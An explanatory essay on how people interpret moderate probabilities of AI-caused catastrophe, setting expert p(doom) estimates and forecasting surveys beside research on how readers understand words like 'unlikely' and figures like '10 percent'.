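# How people interpret moderate probabilities of civilizational catastrophe

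## Forecasts that give catastrophe a one-in-ten chance

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think the technology could cause a civilizational catastrophe. The term covers several outcomes, from the death of a tenth of humanity to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Researchers usually state the danger as a probability, often a moderate one between about 5 and 30 percent. Someone who gives such a figure thinks the catastrophe will probably not happen, but is far more likely than the risks most people accept without thinking about them. People in the field call this figure a person's p(doom), short for "probability of doom".

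Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that the technology will wipe out humanity in the coming decades. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called that figure "not grounded on science" and said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong." Hinton answered in October that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific, and that a person told that a bus had a 10 percent chance of crashing would not get on it. Constantin (2026) reported the exchange in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

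The two men were answering different questions. Huang took the figure as a claim about whether the catastrophe will happen, and on that question 10 percent means "probably not". Hinton's bus example is about what to do, which also depends on how bad the outcome would be and what people would have to give up to avoid it. Someone who hears a 10 percent forecast and concludes that the catastrophe probably won't happen still has to decide what to do about the risk.

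### What a 10 percent forecast asserts

Some probabilities summarize counts. An insurer that has followed a million drivers for a year knows what fraction of them crashed, and can quote that fraction as the chance for the next driver. Nobody has a million civilizations with advanced AI to count. Hinton's figure is a degree of belief, a probability that expresses how confident a person is in a claim. At 10 percent, he is about as confident of the event as he would be of drawing, blind, the one red ball from a bag that also holds nine white ones. Philosophers often put the idea in terms of bets: someone with this degree of belief would regard 10 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. (For extinction the ticket is only a manner of speaking, since nobody would be left to cash it.)

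Two people can look at the same evidence and hold different degrees of belief without either making an arithmetic mistake. The usual check on such numbers is calibration, which is how closely the stated chances match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 10 percent if it rains on about one in ten of the days she gives a 10 percent chance of rain. Rain on one of those days doesn't make her forecast wrong, but if several hundred of them all stayed dry, she would have been overstating the chance.

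Judging calibration takes many forecasts, and a catastrophe that ends or cripples civilization provides only one. Suppose one researcher gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in some period, another gives 1 percent, and no catastrophe happens. The first had given that outcome 90 percent and the second 99 percent, so the evidence favors the second by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. A listener who found the two equally credible beforehand should now favor the second by about 52 to 48. A catastrophe would have favored the first by a factor of ten, which is much stronger evidence but still wouldn't refute the second, because events with a 1 percent chance do sometimes happen. Separating the two would take a series of forecasts. After thirty independent questions of this kind with no event in any of them, the evidence would favor the researcher who kept giving 1 percent over the one who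 kept giving 10 percent by a factor of about 17.

Forecasters can build a track record on questions that resolve sooner, and it is reasonable to put more trust in those with better records. But nobody has been able to test how far accuracy about elections or next year's AI products carries over to forecasts about the end of civilization.

Huang told CBS in September 2026 that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Such a catastrophe would refute his forecast, but no single outcome could refute a forecast of 10 percent.

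### When a small chance justifies a precaution

If the outcome cannot show whether 10 percent was right, the figure has to earn its keep earlier, when people decide what to do. The simplest rule for that decision compares two sums of money. Let *p* be the probability of the event, *L* the loss it would cause, and *C* the cost of a precaution that fully prevents the loss. Without the precaution the expected loss (the average over many cases like this one) is *p* × *L*. With it, the cost is *C* whatever happens. The precaution pays when *C* is less than *p* × *L*, which is the same as

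*p* > *C* / *L*

A precaution is worth its cost when the probability of the catastrophe exceeds the action threshold, *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of the precaution and *L* is the loss it would prevent. For example, a $10 billion vaccine program that would fully prevent a pandemic with a 5 percent chance of occurring is worth its cost if the pandemic would cause a loss of more than $10 billion / 0.05, or $200 billion. If the loss would be $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 1 percent. The 5 percent forecast is five times that threshold, so the program is worth its cost even though the pandemic probably won't occur.

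Under this rule, a forecaster can consistently expect that an event will not happen and still favor an expensive precaution against it, because 50 percent is not a special threshold. The same reasoning applies to Hinton's bus. Waiting for the next bus takes a few minutes and a crash may kill the passenger, so the threshold for waiting is a tiny fraction of a percent, and 10 percent is far above it. But the comparison makes the decision about AI look easier than it is. Giving up or delaying advanced AI would mean losing much more than a few minutes, including gains in medicine and income, and no individual can avoid the risk alone.

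Real precautions also rarely prevent the whole loss. If one removes only a fraction *e* of the risk, the threshold rises to *C* / (*e* × *L*), and a vaccine program that halves the danger in the example would need a loss above $400 billion. *L* is harder to estimate. Anyone who values human extinction at a quadrillion dollars (a low figure, to many philosophers) gets a threshold of one in 100,000 for a fully effective $10 billion precaution. Forecasts of 5 percent and 30 percent then lead to the same decision, since both are thousands of times above the threshold. The difference between forecasts matters more for costly measures. If a long halt to AI development would cost a tenth of what the catastrophe would destroy, the threshold is 10 percent even for a halt certain to work, and researchers at 5 and 20 percent should disagree about it. The rule also treats a sure cost and an uncertain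 loss of the same average size as equally bad, which many people reject when the possible loss is total.

Many AI experts seem to judge the size of the risk separately from whether it deserves attention. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them. Some 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both. Only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, so the exact shares deserve little weight. But holding both views makes sense, because concern takes little effort and even a small risk can justify it.

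### The estimates and what they refer to

Widely circulated lists of p(doom) figures make the numbers look more comparable than they are. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent is about AI wiping out humanity. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives 10 to 25 percent for the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). That outcome need not involve extinction, and the estimate has no date. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and another founder of the field, said in 2023 that he saw a 20 percent probability that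 AI "turns out catastrophic", an even less specific outcome.

The time horizon matters as much as the outcome. Spread evenly, a 10 percent chance over ten years is a risk of about 1 percent a year, while the same chance spread from now to 2100 is about 0.14 percent a year. In September 2026, Hinton told the BBC program *Newsnight* that 10 percent seemed a not unreasonable estimate. He was broadly agreeing with Jacob Coxon, a researcher then leaving Anthropic, who had put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. Hinton said he had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years off, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less, according to 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview. If the percentage stays the same while the window shrinks, the estimated annual risk rises, but a listener who remembers only "10 percent"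 would not notice the change.

Hinton does not claim precision. He told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", as Axios reported, and he said on *Newsnight* that nobody knows how to make a good estimate. He also called an estimate of 1 percent foolish. He seems to mean mostly that the chance is not negligible, without insisting on the exact figure. People separately dispute whether such a rough belief should be given a number at all.

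Other well-known people give estimates far outside the moderate range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer, at below 0.01 percent and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, at above 95 percent. It lists the safety researchers Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks at 46 percent and above 80 percent, respectively. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy appears there at 99.9 percent, in Field at 99 percent and in Axios at 99.99 percent. The chance of escape implied by his three figures ranges from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. The people on such lists also became known partly for their views on the subject.

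In the fall of 2023, the largest survey of AI researchers asked 2,778 of them about the future of AI, and 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers, while at least half said 5 percent or less. A report that AI researchers say 5 percent and a report that they say 16 percent can therefore both be accurate descriptions of the same data. The question set no deadline, and a version limited to the next hundred years had a mean of 14.4 percent.

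Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put an adapted form of the question to the audience of a talk at Harvard. Soares, who heads an institute working on AI risk, was speaking about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from 50 percent to 70 percent. They had chosen to attend, and they were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The answer options also had verbal labels, and 5 to 20 percent was labelled "unlikely". By that scale, Hinton thinks human extinction from AI is unlikely, which is a fair description of his estimate, although few people would get that impression from his interviews.

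Two other projects specified both the outcome and the date. Each asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. One, a forecasting tournament that reported its results in 2023, compared the forecasts of specialists in the relevant risks with those of superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on shorter-range questions. The other, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asked experts in May and June 2026, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives its results for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

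| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2023 report | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Domain experts, 2023 report | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The superforecasters' median for 2100 is less than a fifth of the domain experts'. Their record is a reason to listen to them, but they earned it on questions that resolved within months or a few years. The experts know the subject better, but may have entered the field because it worried them. Neither consideration settles which group is closer. An estimate can also depend heavily on one assumption. In the 2026 panel, the median for 2100 ranges from 2 to 10 percent depending only on the speed of AI progress. Huang's estimate of zero was for 2030, while Hinton was speaking of decades. Huang's figure looks less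 eccentric beside the table's medians for 2030, which are only 1 percent even among experts who assumed rapid progress.

Estimates are higher when "catastrophe" is defined more broadly. The same panel's median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62 percent. In an MIT study of June 2026, a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. In that study, a catastrophe was any event with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A headline about "a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe" could refer to that study or to Coxon's forecast of the chance that everyone dies.

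People can now also get an estimate from a chatbot. In November 2026 Kauk put the exact wording of the 2023 survey question to 241 large language models, the systems behind chatbots, from 33 developers. He ran each model five times at every reasoning setting it offers, and asked for a probability, a 90 percent interval, a main cause and a short explanation. The median estimate was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The human researchers' answers to the same question varied five times as much. More expensive models tended to give higher estimates, from about 7 percent for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13 percent at the most expensive. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimate but raised the upper end of the interval.

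Published polls and commentary were probably in the models' training data, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so their answers are not equivalent to 241 more expert opinions. Kauk thinks the figure plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, further shaped by how developers train their models to respond. He warns that AI systems may therefore convey a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans. Someone who asks several chatbots will get roughly 10 percent from most of them and may take the agreement as confirmation, even though researchers' answers to the same question ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

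## How people read words such as "unlikely"

A forecaster who would rather not give a number can call an AI catastrophe "unlikely" or "a real possibility". Psychologists call such phrases verbal probabilities. Survey designers use them too, as Kestin and Soares did in the labels on their answer scale. People use them all the time and tend to assume that everyone else gives them the same meaning.

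In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates concluded that an attack that year on Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow three years earlier, "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board behind the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had gone over the text together and agreed on the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from a 20 percent chance to an 80 percent chance.

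Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart to prevent this. They began with eleven phrases but cut the list to five after deciding that the evidence could never support such fine distinctions. "Probably not" meant a 30 percent chance that the event would happen, give or take 10 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7 percent, give or take 5. Kent accepted "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not" and told readers it meant about a one-in-four chance. On this chart, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe counts as "almost certainly not". The chart has no phrase for chances between 12 and 20 percent, where most of Hinton's range lies.

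The chart never became official. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought he was forcing false precision on ordinary language. They also argued that many readers are poets too, and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Kent said he deplored this but admitted it was true. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, another intelligence writer, David Wark, surveyed terms for probability and found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on the others.

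### The climate panel's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, later adopted the kind of fixed vocabulary Kent had wanted. Its guidelines define "unlikely" as a chance below 33 percent, "very unlikely" as below 10 percent and "exceptionally unlikely" as below 1 percent. Psychologists could therefore compare these definitions with how readers interpreted the phrases.

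*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an experiment in which 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, some with the probability term changed. For each sentence, they estimated the probability that the report's authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant. One group got no help with the phrases, and another could open the panel's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each phrase, with one group shown the panel's full range and the other a narrower range within it.

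| Phrase | IPCC definition | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence contained no numbers, readers' interpretations tended toward the middle of the scale, and the median reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent. The table of definitions helped only a little. Among people who could open it, 52 percent still gave a range for "very unlikely" entirely above the panel's limit of 10 percent, about the same share as among people who had no table.

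Some of this drift may come from the task. Anyone unsure about a phrase that means "under 10 percent" has far more room to err upward than downward. Half of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained a second negative, as in the claim that heat waves are very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. A reader who lost track of the negatives could have given the chance of the opposite event. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase, which counts against confusion over the negatives as an explanation.

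Printing the panel's numerical definitions in the sentence, beside the words, reduced the share of best estimates that fell outside them from 53 to 41 percent. This was a smaller drop than might be expected, given that readers could see the definitions. The median estimate for "very unlikely" was still 17 percent, well above the printed limit.

Budescu and other colleagues found the same drift in a 2014 study that repeated the experiment with more than 11,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers everywhere placed the phrases closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70 percent, according to a summary by Fordham University. Adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme phrases. Budescu (2016) urged the panel to print a range beside each phrase and to let its authors narrow that range where the evidence allowed.

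Probability words are even harder to interpret when the event is vague. In the 2009 study, people read that a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation is very unlikely, and they had to decide what counts as large and abrupt as well as what counts as very unlikely. Readers of forecasts about AI "doom" likewise have to decide what counts as doom.

Taken alone, these studies suggest that a speaker who calls a 5 percent risk "very unlikely" will make it sound bigger than it is. But the studies measured only the number that readers attach to a phrase, and people can act differently on two phrases even when they attach the same number to both.

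### Similar chances, opposite advice

In an experiment published in 1999 by the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun, people advised a friend with migraines on whether to try a costly new treatment. In one group, told that doctors saw "some possibility" that it would help her, about nine in ten recommended it. In another, told that it was "quite uncertain" that it would help, only about a third did. When asked what probability each phrase meant, people put both at a little over 30 percent.

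Phrases differ in whether they draw attention to an event happening or to its not happening, which Teigen and Brun call directionality. A simple way to find a phrase's direction is to have people finish a sentence. They usually complete "There is a chance of a flood, because" with something that makes a flood more plausible, such as heavy rain, but complete "It is unlikely that there will be a flood, because" with a reason the area should stay dry.

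*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with a total of 4,150 participants. In one, 481 British residents read either that an event was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it. On average, they put "unlikely" at 24 percent, slightly higher than "a small possibility" at 19 percent. But when they chose a reason to complete a sentence about a flood, 97 percent of those given "unlikely" chose a reason why the flood wouldn't happen, compared with 20 percent of those given "a small possibility".

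A phrase can direct readers to reasons against an event without containing a negative. "The likelihood is low", which the IPCC also recommends, led 86 percent of readers in another of the experiments to choose the reason against. The alternatives are less clear-cut. When the phrase was "a small probability", 43 percent gave reasons against the flood. In *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, Jenkins and Harris paired "doubtful", which people translated as 25 percent, with "small chance", which they translated as about 30 percent, for their own flood experiment. Jenkins and Harris suspect that "small chance" is ambiguous in direction, presumably because "chance" directs readers to reasons for the event and "small" to reasons against it.

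Numerical probabilities seem to draw more attention to the possibility that an event will happen than the word "unlikely" does. Juanchich and colleagues showed 802 people a statement about global warming reaching 3 degrees Celsius. When the statement gave the chance as "10–33%", 79 percent thought it drew attention to the possibility that this would happen. When it used "unlikely", the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's prescribed term for that range, 34 percent thought so.

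Readers also seem to take "unlikely" as a reply to someone else's estimate. In earlier work that Juanchich and colleagues cite, people more often called a 30 percent chance "unlikely" when it followed another speaker's estimate of 50 percent, and "a chance" when it followed an estimate of 10 percent. For the same reason, two AI researchers who both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent might choose different words, and a listener who hears only one of them would not guess that they agree. One answering Yudkowsky's 95 percent will probably call catastrophe unlikely, while one answering Huang's zero will probably say there is a real chance of it.

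This may explain why the wording of a probability also affects how much agreement people expect among experts. Participants who read that it was "unlikely" that warming would reach 3 degrees guessed that 42 of every 100 climate scientists would agree with the statement. The guess was 59 with "a small probability" and 62 with "10–33%". If people read statements about AI in the same way, an expert who calls extinction "unlikely" may sound as if she is disputing other experts' warnings, even when her estimate is the same as theirs.

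The evidence on how the wording affects people's feelings and actions is less consistent. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players evacuated less often when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability". In the experiment on 3 degrees of warming, the wording made no difference to how concerned people were. One participant said the negative phrase could itself be alarming because it sounded like a denial of the problem's seriousness. In another experiment in the series, with 873 people, those who read "a small probability" were more concerned. In the University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025), Juanchich argues that communities cannot safely ignore a 20 percent chance of extreme sea-level rise, and that calling it "unlikely" may make the public less willing to prepare. Her experiments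 are better evidence that the wording affects people's attention than that it affects their willingness to prepare.

### Outcomes beyond anything observed

In most studies of verbal probabilities, researchers name an event and ask participants how likely it is. Teigen and others instead asked which outcome a given phrase fits. In a typical task, participants see a histogram, a bar chart of how often each result occurred. It might show how long a sample of laptop batteries lasted, from 2.5 to 4.5 hours. Participants then complete a sentence such as "It is improbable that the battery will last ___ hours."

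When people translate "improbable" into a number, they usually give something between 10 and 30 percent. But in *Improbable outcomes*, Teigen, Juanchich and Riege (2013) showed people a chart of how long a sample of batteries had lasted, and found that they used the word differently. People thought 5 or 6 hours, which was longer than any battery in the sample had lasted, was a better example of an improbable lifetime than those that 10 percent of the batteries had reached. They likewise gave as an "improbable" exam grade one that no student had yet received. Researchers call this the extremity effect, the tendency to apply "unlikely" and similar words to outcomes beyond any that have been observed.

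These answers are correct, since if no battery has ever lasted 6 hours, the next one is unlikely to. But misunderstandings arise when a forecaster uses "unlikely" for something with a real chance and the audience takes it in the other sense. Teigen and colleagues also found signs of this. When participants read that climate experts considered a sea-level rise of 100 centimeters by 2100 "improbable", they assumed that the experts' highest estimates were well below 100 centimeters. The experts could have meant that 100 centimeters was at the top of their range, with a chance of perhaps one in ten, but the participants took them to have ruled it out.

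Juanchich and colleagues showed people a graph of how many climate models projected each amount of sea-level rise and had them complete a sentence about it. When the sentence used "unlikely", 60 percent chose an amount that no model had projected, compared with 11 percent when it used "a small possibility". Trouble reading the graph does not explain the effect, because the 86 percent of participants who answered three test questions about it correctly chose amounts outside the projections as often as the other participants did.

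People mostly predict middle outcomes when they can choose both the probability phrase and the outcome. In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023), 114 British residents made such predictions. Most of their statements were about the middle of the range, and only 15 percent were about extreme values. Whether people focus on extreme outcomes depends on the particular word, and some words mislead in the opposite direction. In an earlier study that the paper describes, people looking at a distribution of projections called a sea-level rise of 45 centimeters "possible" although only 10 percent of the projections showed it. The same people then estimated its chance at 50 percent. So someone who says that an AI catastrophe is "possible", and means about 10 percent, may leave a listener thinking the chance is about 50 percent.

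Adding a number to "unlikely" does more to prevent misreading when the number comes first. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, report from their own earlier experiments that people who read "unlikely (20% likelihood)" still tend to choose outcomes that the chart shows never occurred. Reversing the phrase to "20% likelihood (unlikely)" nearly eliminates this tendency, and people given only the number don't show it. The researchers link the result to directionality. A reader who sees "unlikely" first is presumably already thinking about the event not happening when she reaches the number.

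Budescu and colleagues found that putting the number after the word helped when readers were asked for a probability, but it may still have left many readers picturing something that never happens. It isn't clear that dropping the word would be better. *‘Unlikely’ Outcomes Might Never Occur*, an earlier experiment with the same kind of task, found that readers given both the word and the number still preferred high values, but their estimates were more accurate than with the number alone. The choice between words and numbers also affects how much credibility a forecaster loses if the "unlikely" event occurs.

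### When the outcome is severe

The number people attach to a phrase also depends on what the phrase describes. Elke Weber and Denis Hilton (1990) had people put numbers on the probability words in medical forecasts. The answers varied with how serious the condition was and how common people believed it to be. People tend to read a verbal probability as a higher number when the event is worse, which is called the severity effect.

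The effect of severity on how people read "likely" is hard to separate from the effect of frequency. The word is vague, and people seem to interpret it partly by the base rate, which is how often such events happen anyway. When a doctor says a patient is likely to catch a cold this winter, the word conveys a higher probability than when it describes a rare infection. If two conditions differ in both seriousness and perceived frequency, either might explain a difference in how people read the word. Rarity could also hide an effect of severity, since grave illnesses are mostly rarer than mild ones and a lower base rate leads people to infer a lower probability.

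Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) varied how bad an outcome was while holding its base rate constant. People read probability phrases as higher probabilities when the outcome was worse. Severity therefore seems to affect interpretation independently of base rates, although perceived base rates also matter and may have the larger effect when two events differ greatly in how common they are.

One explanation is that people know a doctor may soften bad news by saying "possibly" when she means "probably", and they correct for it. Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert (2006) found that readers put a higher number on "possibly" when a doctor used it about deafness than about insomnia, and that readers who thought the doctor was being tactful accounted for much of the difference. This explanation fits a doctor talking to a patient better than a scientist warning the public, because listeners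 may suspect the scientist of exaggerating. Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag (2003) found that people choose stronger probability words for worse events, and audiences seem to expect this. A reader who discounts the wording for that reason will underestimate a severe risk described on a scale like the IPCC's, where each word has the same probability range however bad the event.

For a disaster, the severity effect should lead people to read "unlikely" as a higher probability, while the extremity effect should lead them to place the event outside the range of things that happen. The experiments don't show clearly which effect is stronger, partly because participants in severity studies estimate a probability, while those in extremity studies name an outcome. Someone could read "an unlikely flood" as a 25 percent chance and still picture water higher than any on record. Similarly, the British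 participants gave "unlikely" a higher number than "a small possibility" and then explained why the flood would not come.

The extremity effect persists when the outcome is severe, since researchers have found it with floods, volcanic eruptions and sea-level rise as well as with batteries. Its practical importance is harder to judge. Jenkins and colleagues cite two studies that compared words with numbers and had opposite results. In one, about drug side effects with chances of 14 percent or less, people were more willing to take the drug when they saw numbers, apparently because words made the risk seem greater. In the other, about volcanic eruptions with chances such as 45–55 and 73–83 percent, more people recommended evacuation when they saw numbers. Budescu and colleagues found that people read probability words as closer to the middle of the scale, which could explain much of this difference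 because it makes small risks sound larger and large risks sound smaller. If so, replacing "unlikely" with "10 percent" could lower the probability people have in mind while making the event seem more like something that could happen.

No study of these phrases appears to have used human extinction as the event, and the results for other disasters may not carry over. The extreme severity of extinction should lead people to read a phrase as a higher probability, but readers who rely on the base rate would read it as a lower one, because extinction has never happened to humanity. The histogram task doesn't fit well either, because extinction either happens or it doesn't, and there are no past cases to chart. But people mostly complete sentences containing "unlikely" with outcomes that have no precedent. A listener who hears that AI is unlikely to cause human extinction may therefore think it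 as improbable as the six-hour battery, even if the speaker meant a chance of one in ten.

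## How people read a number such as 10%

Saying "10 percent" instead of "unlikely" prevents one kind of confusion. Kent's colleagues agreed on the words "serious possibility" while privately meaning anything from 20 to 80 percent, which they couldn't have done with a figure. But people who hear "10 percent" still have to work out what it is 10 percent of. The same figure can also seem larger or smaller depending on the event, whether it is given as a percentage or as "1 in 10", and whether the forecaster splits it into parts.

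### Percent of what?

The probabilities most people know best are chances of rain. In the fall of 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). Respondents chose among three readings: rain in 30 percent of the region, rain for 30 percent of the time, or rain on 30 percent of the days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last, that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten.

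Two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' reading. Only between a fifth and a third of people in the European cities did, and their most common choice was that it would rain 30 percent of the time. Of the three readings, the Europeans most often called the meteorologists' the least appropriate, and one person in Milan said, "A percentage of days is most absurd."

Most of these people understood the number itself. When asked to explain the forecast in their own words, many correctly restated it as a 3 in 10 chance or as odds of 7 to 3 against. But they disagreed about the reference class, the set of cases the percentage refers to. Several people in New York and Berlin thought that three meteorologists in ten expected rain, and a woman in Berlin pictured 100 clouds, 30 of them black.

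The choice of reference class determines whether the event itself is uncertain. Under the meteorologists' interpretation, tomorrow may stay dry. Under the other two, it will certainly rain, and only the location and duration are uncertain. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30 to 50 percent chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30 to 50 percent of their own sexual encounters, and they seemed less anxious once he described the risk as a number of patients out of ten.

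People can misread forecasts about AI in similar ways. A listener could take "a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe" to mean that one AI expert in ten expects a catastrophe and the other nine reject the idea. Or she could think that a catastrophe will happen and kill a tenth of humanity. The second mistake is easy to make because some forecasting projects define a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's population, so their reports use percentages for both the probability and the death toll.

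Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend always stating the reference class, the set of cases a probability refers to. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain could add that in three out of ten cases when meteorologists make this prediction, at least a trace of rain falls the next day. For a one-time event, the speaker has no such set of cases to point to. In 1971, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler proposed that even a rain forecast describes a unique situation, and they defined its probability by the bet a forecaster would accept. Gigerenzer and colleagues object that meteorologists still check their accuracy over many days.

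An AI researcher could avoid the problem by naming a different reference class, such as all the events to which she gives a 10 percent chance. She could also describe imagined futures, as a young woman in Athens did when she explained a 30 percent chance of rain: "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow."

Experience with probabilities helps people interpret them only a little. People who had lived with rain percentages for more of their lives chose the meteorologists' interpretation somewhat more often, but the correlation was only 0.2. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) reports psychologist Susan Joslyn's finding that many Americans still take a 20 percent chance of rain to mean rain over 20 percent of the area or for 20 percent of the time. Official explanations can add to the confusion.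 In 2002 the Dutch weather service's website explained a 10 to 30 percent chance as "almost none" and "almost nowhere", which confuses the likelihood of rain with its extent and treats most of the moderate range as negligible.

This confusion made little difference to what people said they would do about rain. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain would have to be for them to take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 56 percent among people who chose the meteorologists' reading, 54 percent among those who thought the number meant how much of the day it would rain, and 51 percent among those who thought it meant how much of the region would get rain. Whatever people think the number means, they have presumably learned what a 30 percent day is like by living through many of them. Nobody has that kind of experience with a 10 percent chance of extinction,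 so how people interpret the number may matter more there.

### The same number for different events

Context affects how people interpret numerical forecasts, as well as the words tested in the previous experiments. This is more surprising for numbers, because 70 percent ought to mean the same for a cold as for a rare infection, while "likely" is vague enough to mean different things. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, Windschitl and Weber (1999) showed people descriptions of events with an expert's numerical forecast, then asked how certain each event seemed, using scales without numbers. People's sense of certainty changed with the context even when the expert's figure was the same.

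Part of the effect came from how well the event fitted its setting, independently of how often people thought such events happened. Suppose a doctor tells two travelers that they each have a 10 percent chance of catching malaria, one in a tropical swamp and the other at a ski resort. The doctor has already taken the destination into account, so both should be equally worried. But people associate malaria with swamps, so the risk there is likely to feel more real. Windschitl and Weber think that people judge certainty partly by applying rules to the number and partly by association, and that these processes are somewhat independent.

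A study of highway costs shows the same effect with a moderate probability. Teigen (2025) describes the study in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture on his career. Participants saw a chart of a project's possible costs in millions of dollars. There was a 16 percent chance that the cost would fall between 100 and 110 million, in the middle of the chart, and 79 percent of participants called such a cost likely. The highest costs on the chart also had a combined chance of 16 percent, but few participants called those likely. By "likely," participants may have meant only that the narrow middle band contained the most probable costs. Still, they described two equally probable outcomes in opposite ways because one was typical and the other, like human extinction, was extreme.

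Association could also work in the other direction. A listener who thinks of AI as office software may find a 10 percent chance of extinction absurd, while one who has seen many films about murderous machines may find it natural. Neither reaction depends on the evidence behind the estimate. People can also repeat a number accurately without feeling the danger it describes. Windschitl gives the example of a smoker who reports a 45 percent chance of dying from lung cancer, a belief that might have little connection to the gut-level sense of danger that affects whether he smokes. Windschitl therefore argues that questions without numbers may sometimes predict behavior better. In one of his studies, smokers' estimates of this risk also changed when the question listed other causes of death.

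Numbers point less clearly than words toward an event or away from it. Teigen compares a probability and its complement to the drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces in profile. A 20 percent chance of a new pandemic within ten years sounds alarming, he notes, while an 80 percent chance of no pandemic sounds reassuring. Teigen and Brun's *Ambiguous Probabilities* (2000) is about when a probability of 0.3 reflects a possibility and when it expresses a doubt. The number alone doesn't settle this, because 0.3 is both a chance that something happens and a reason to expect that it won't.

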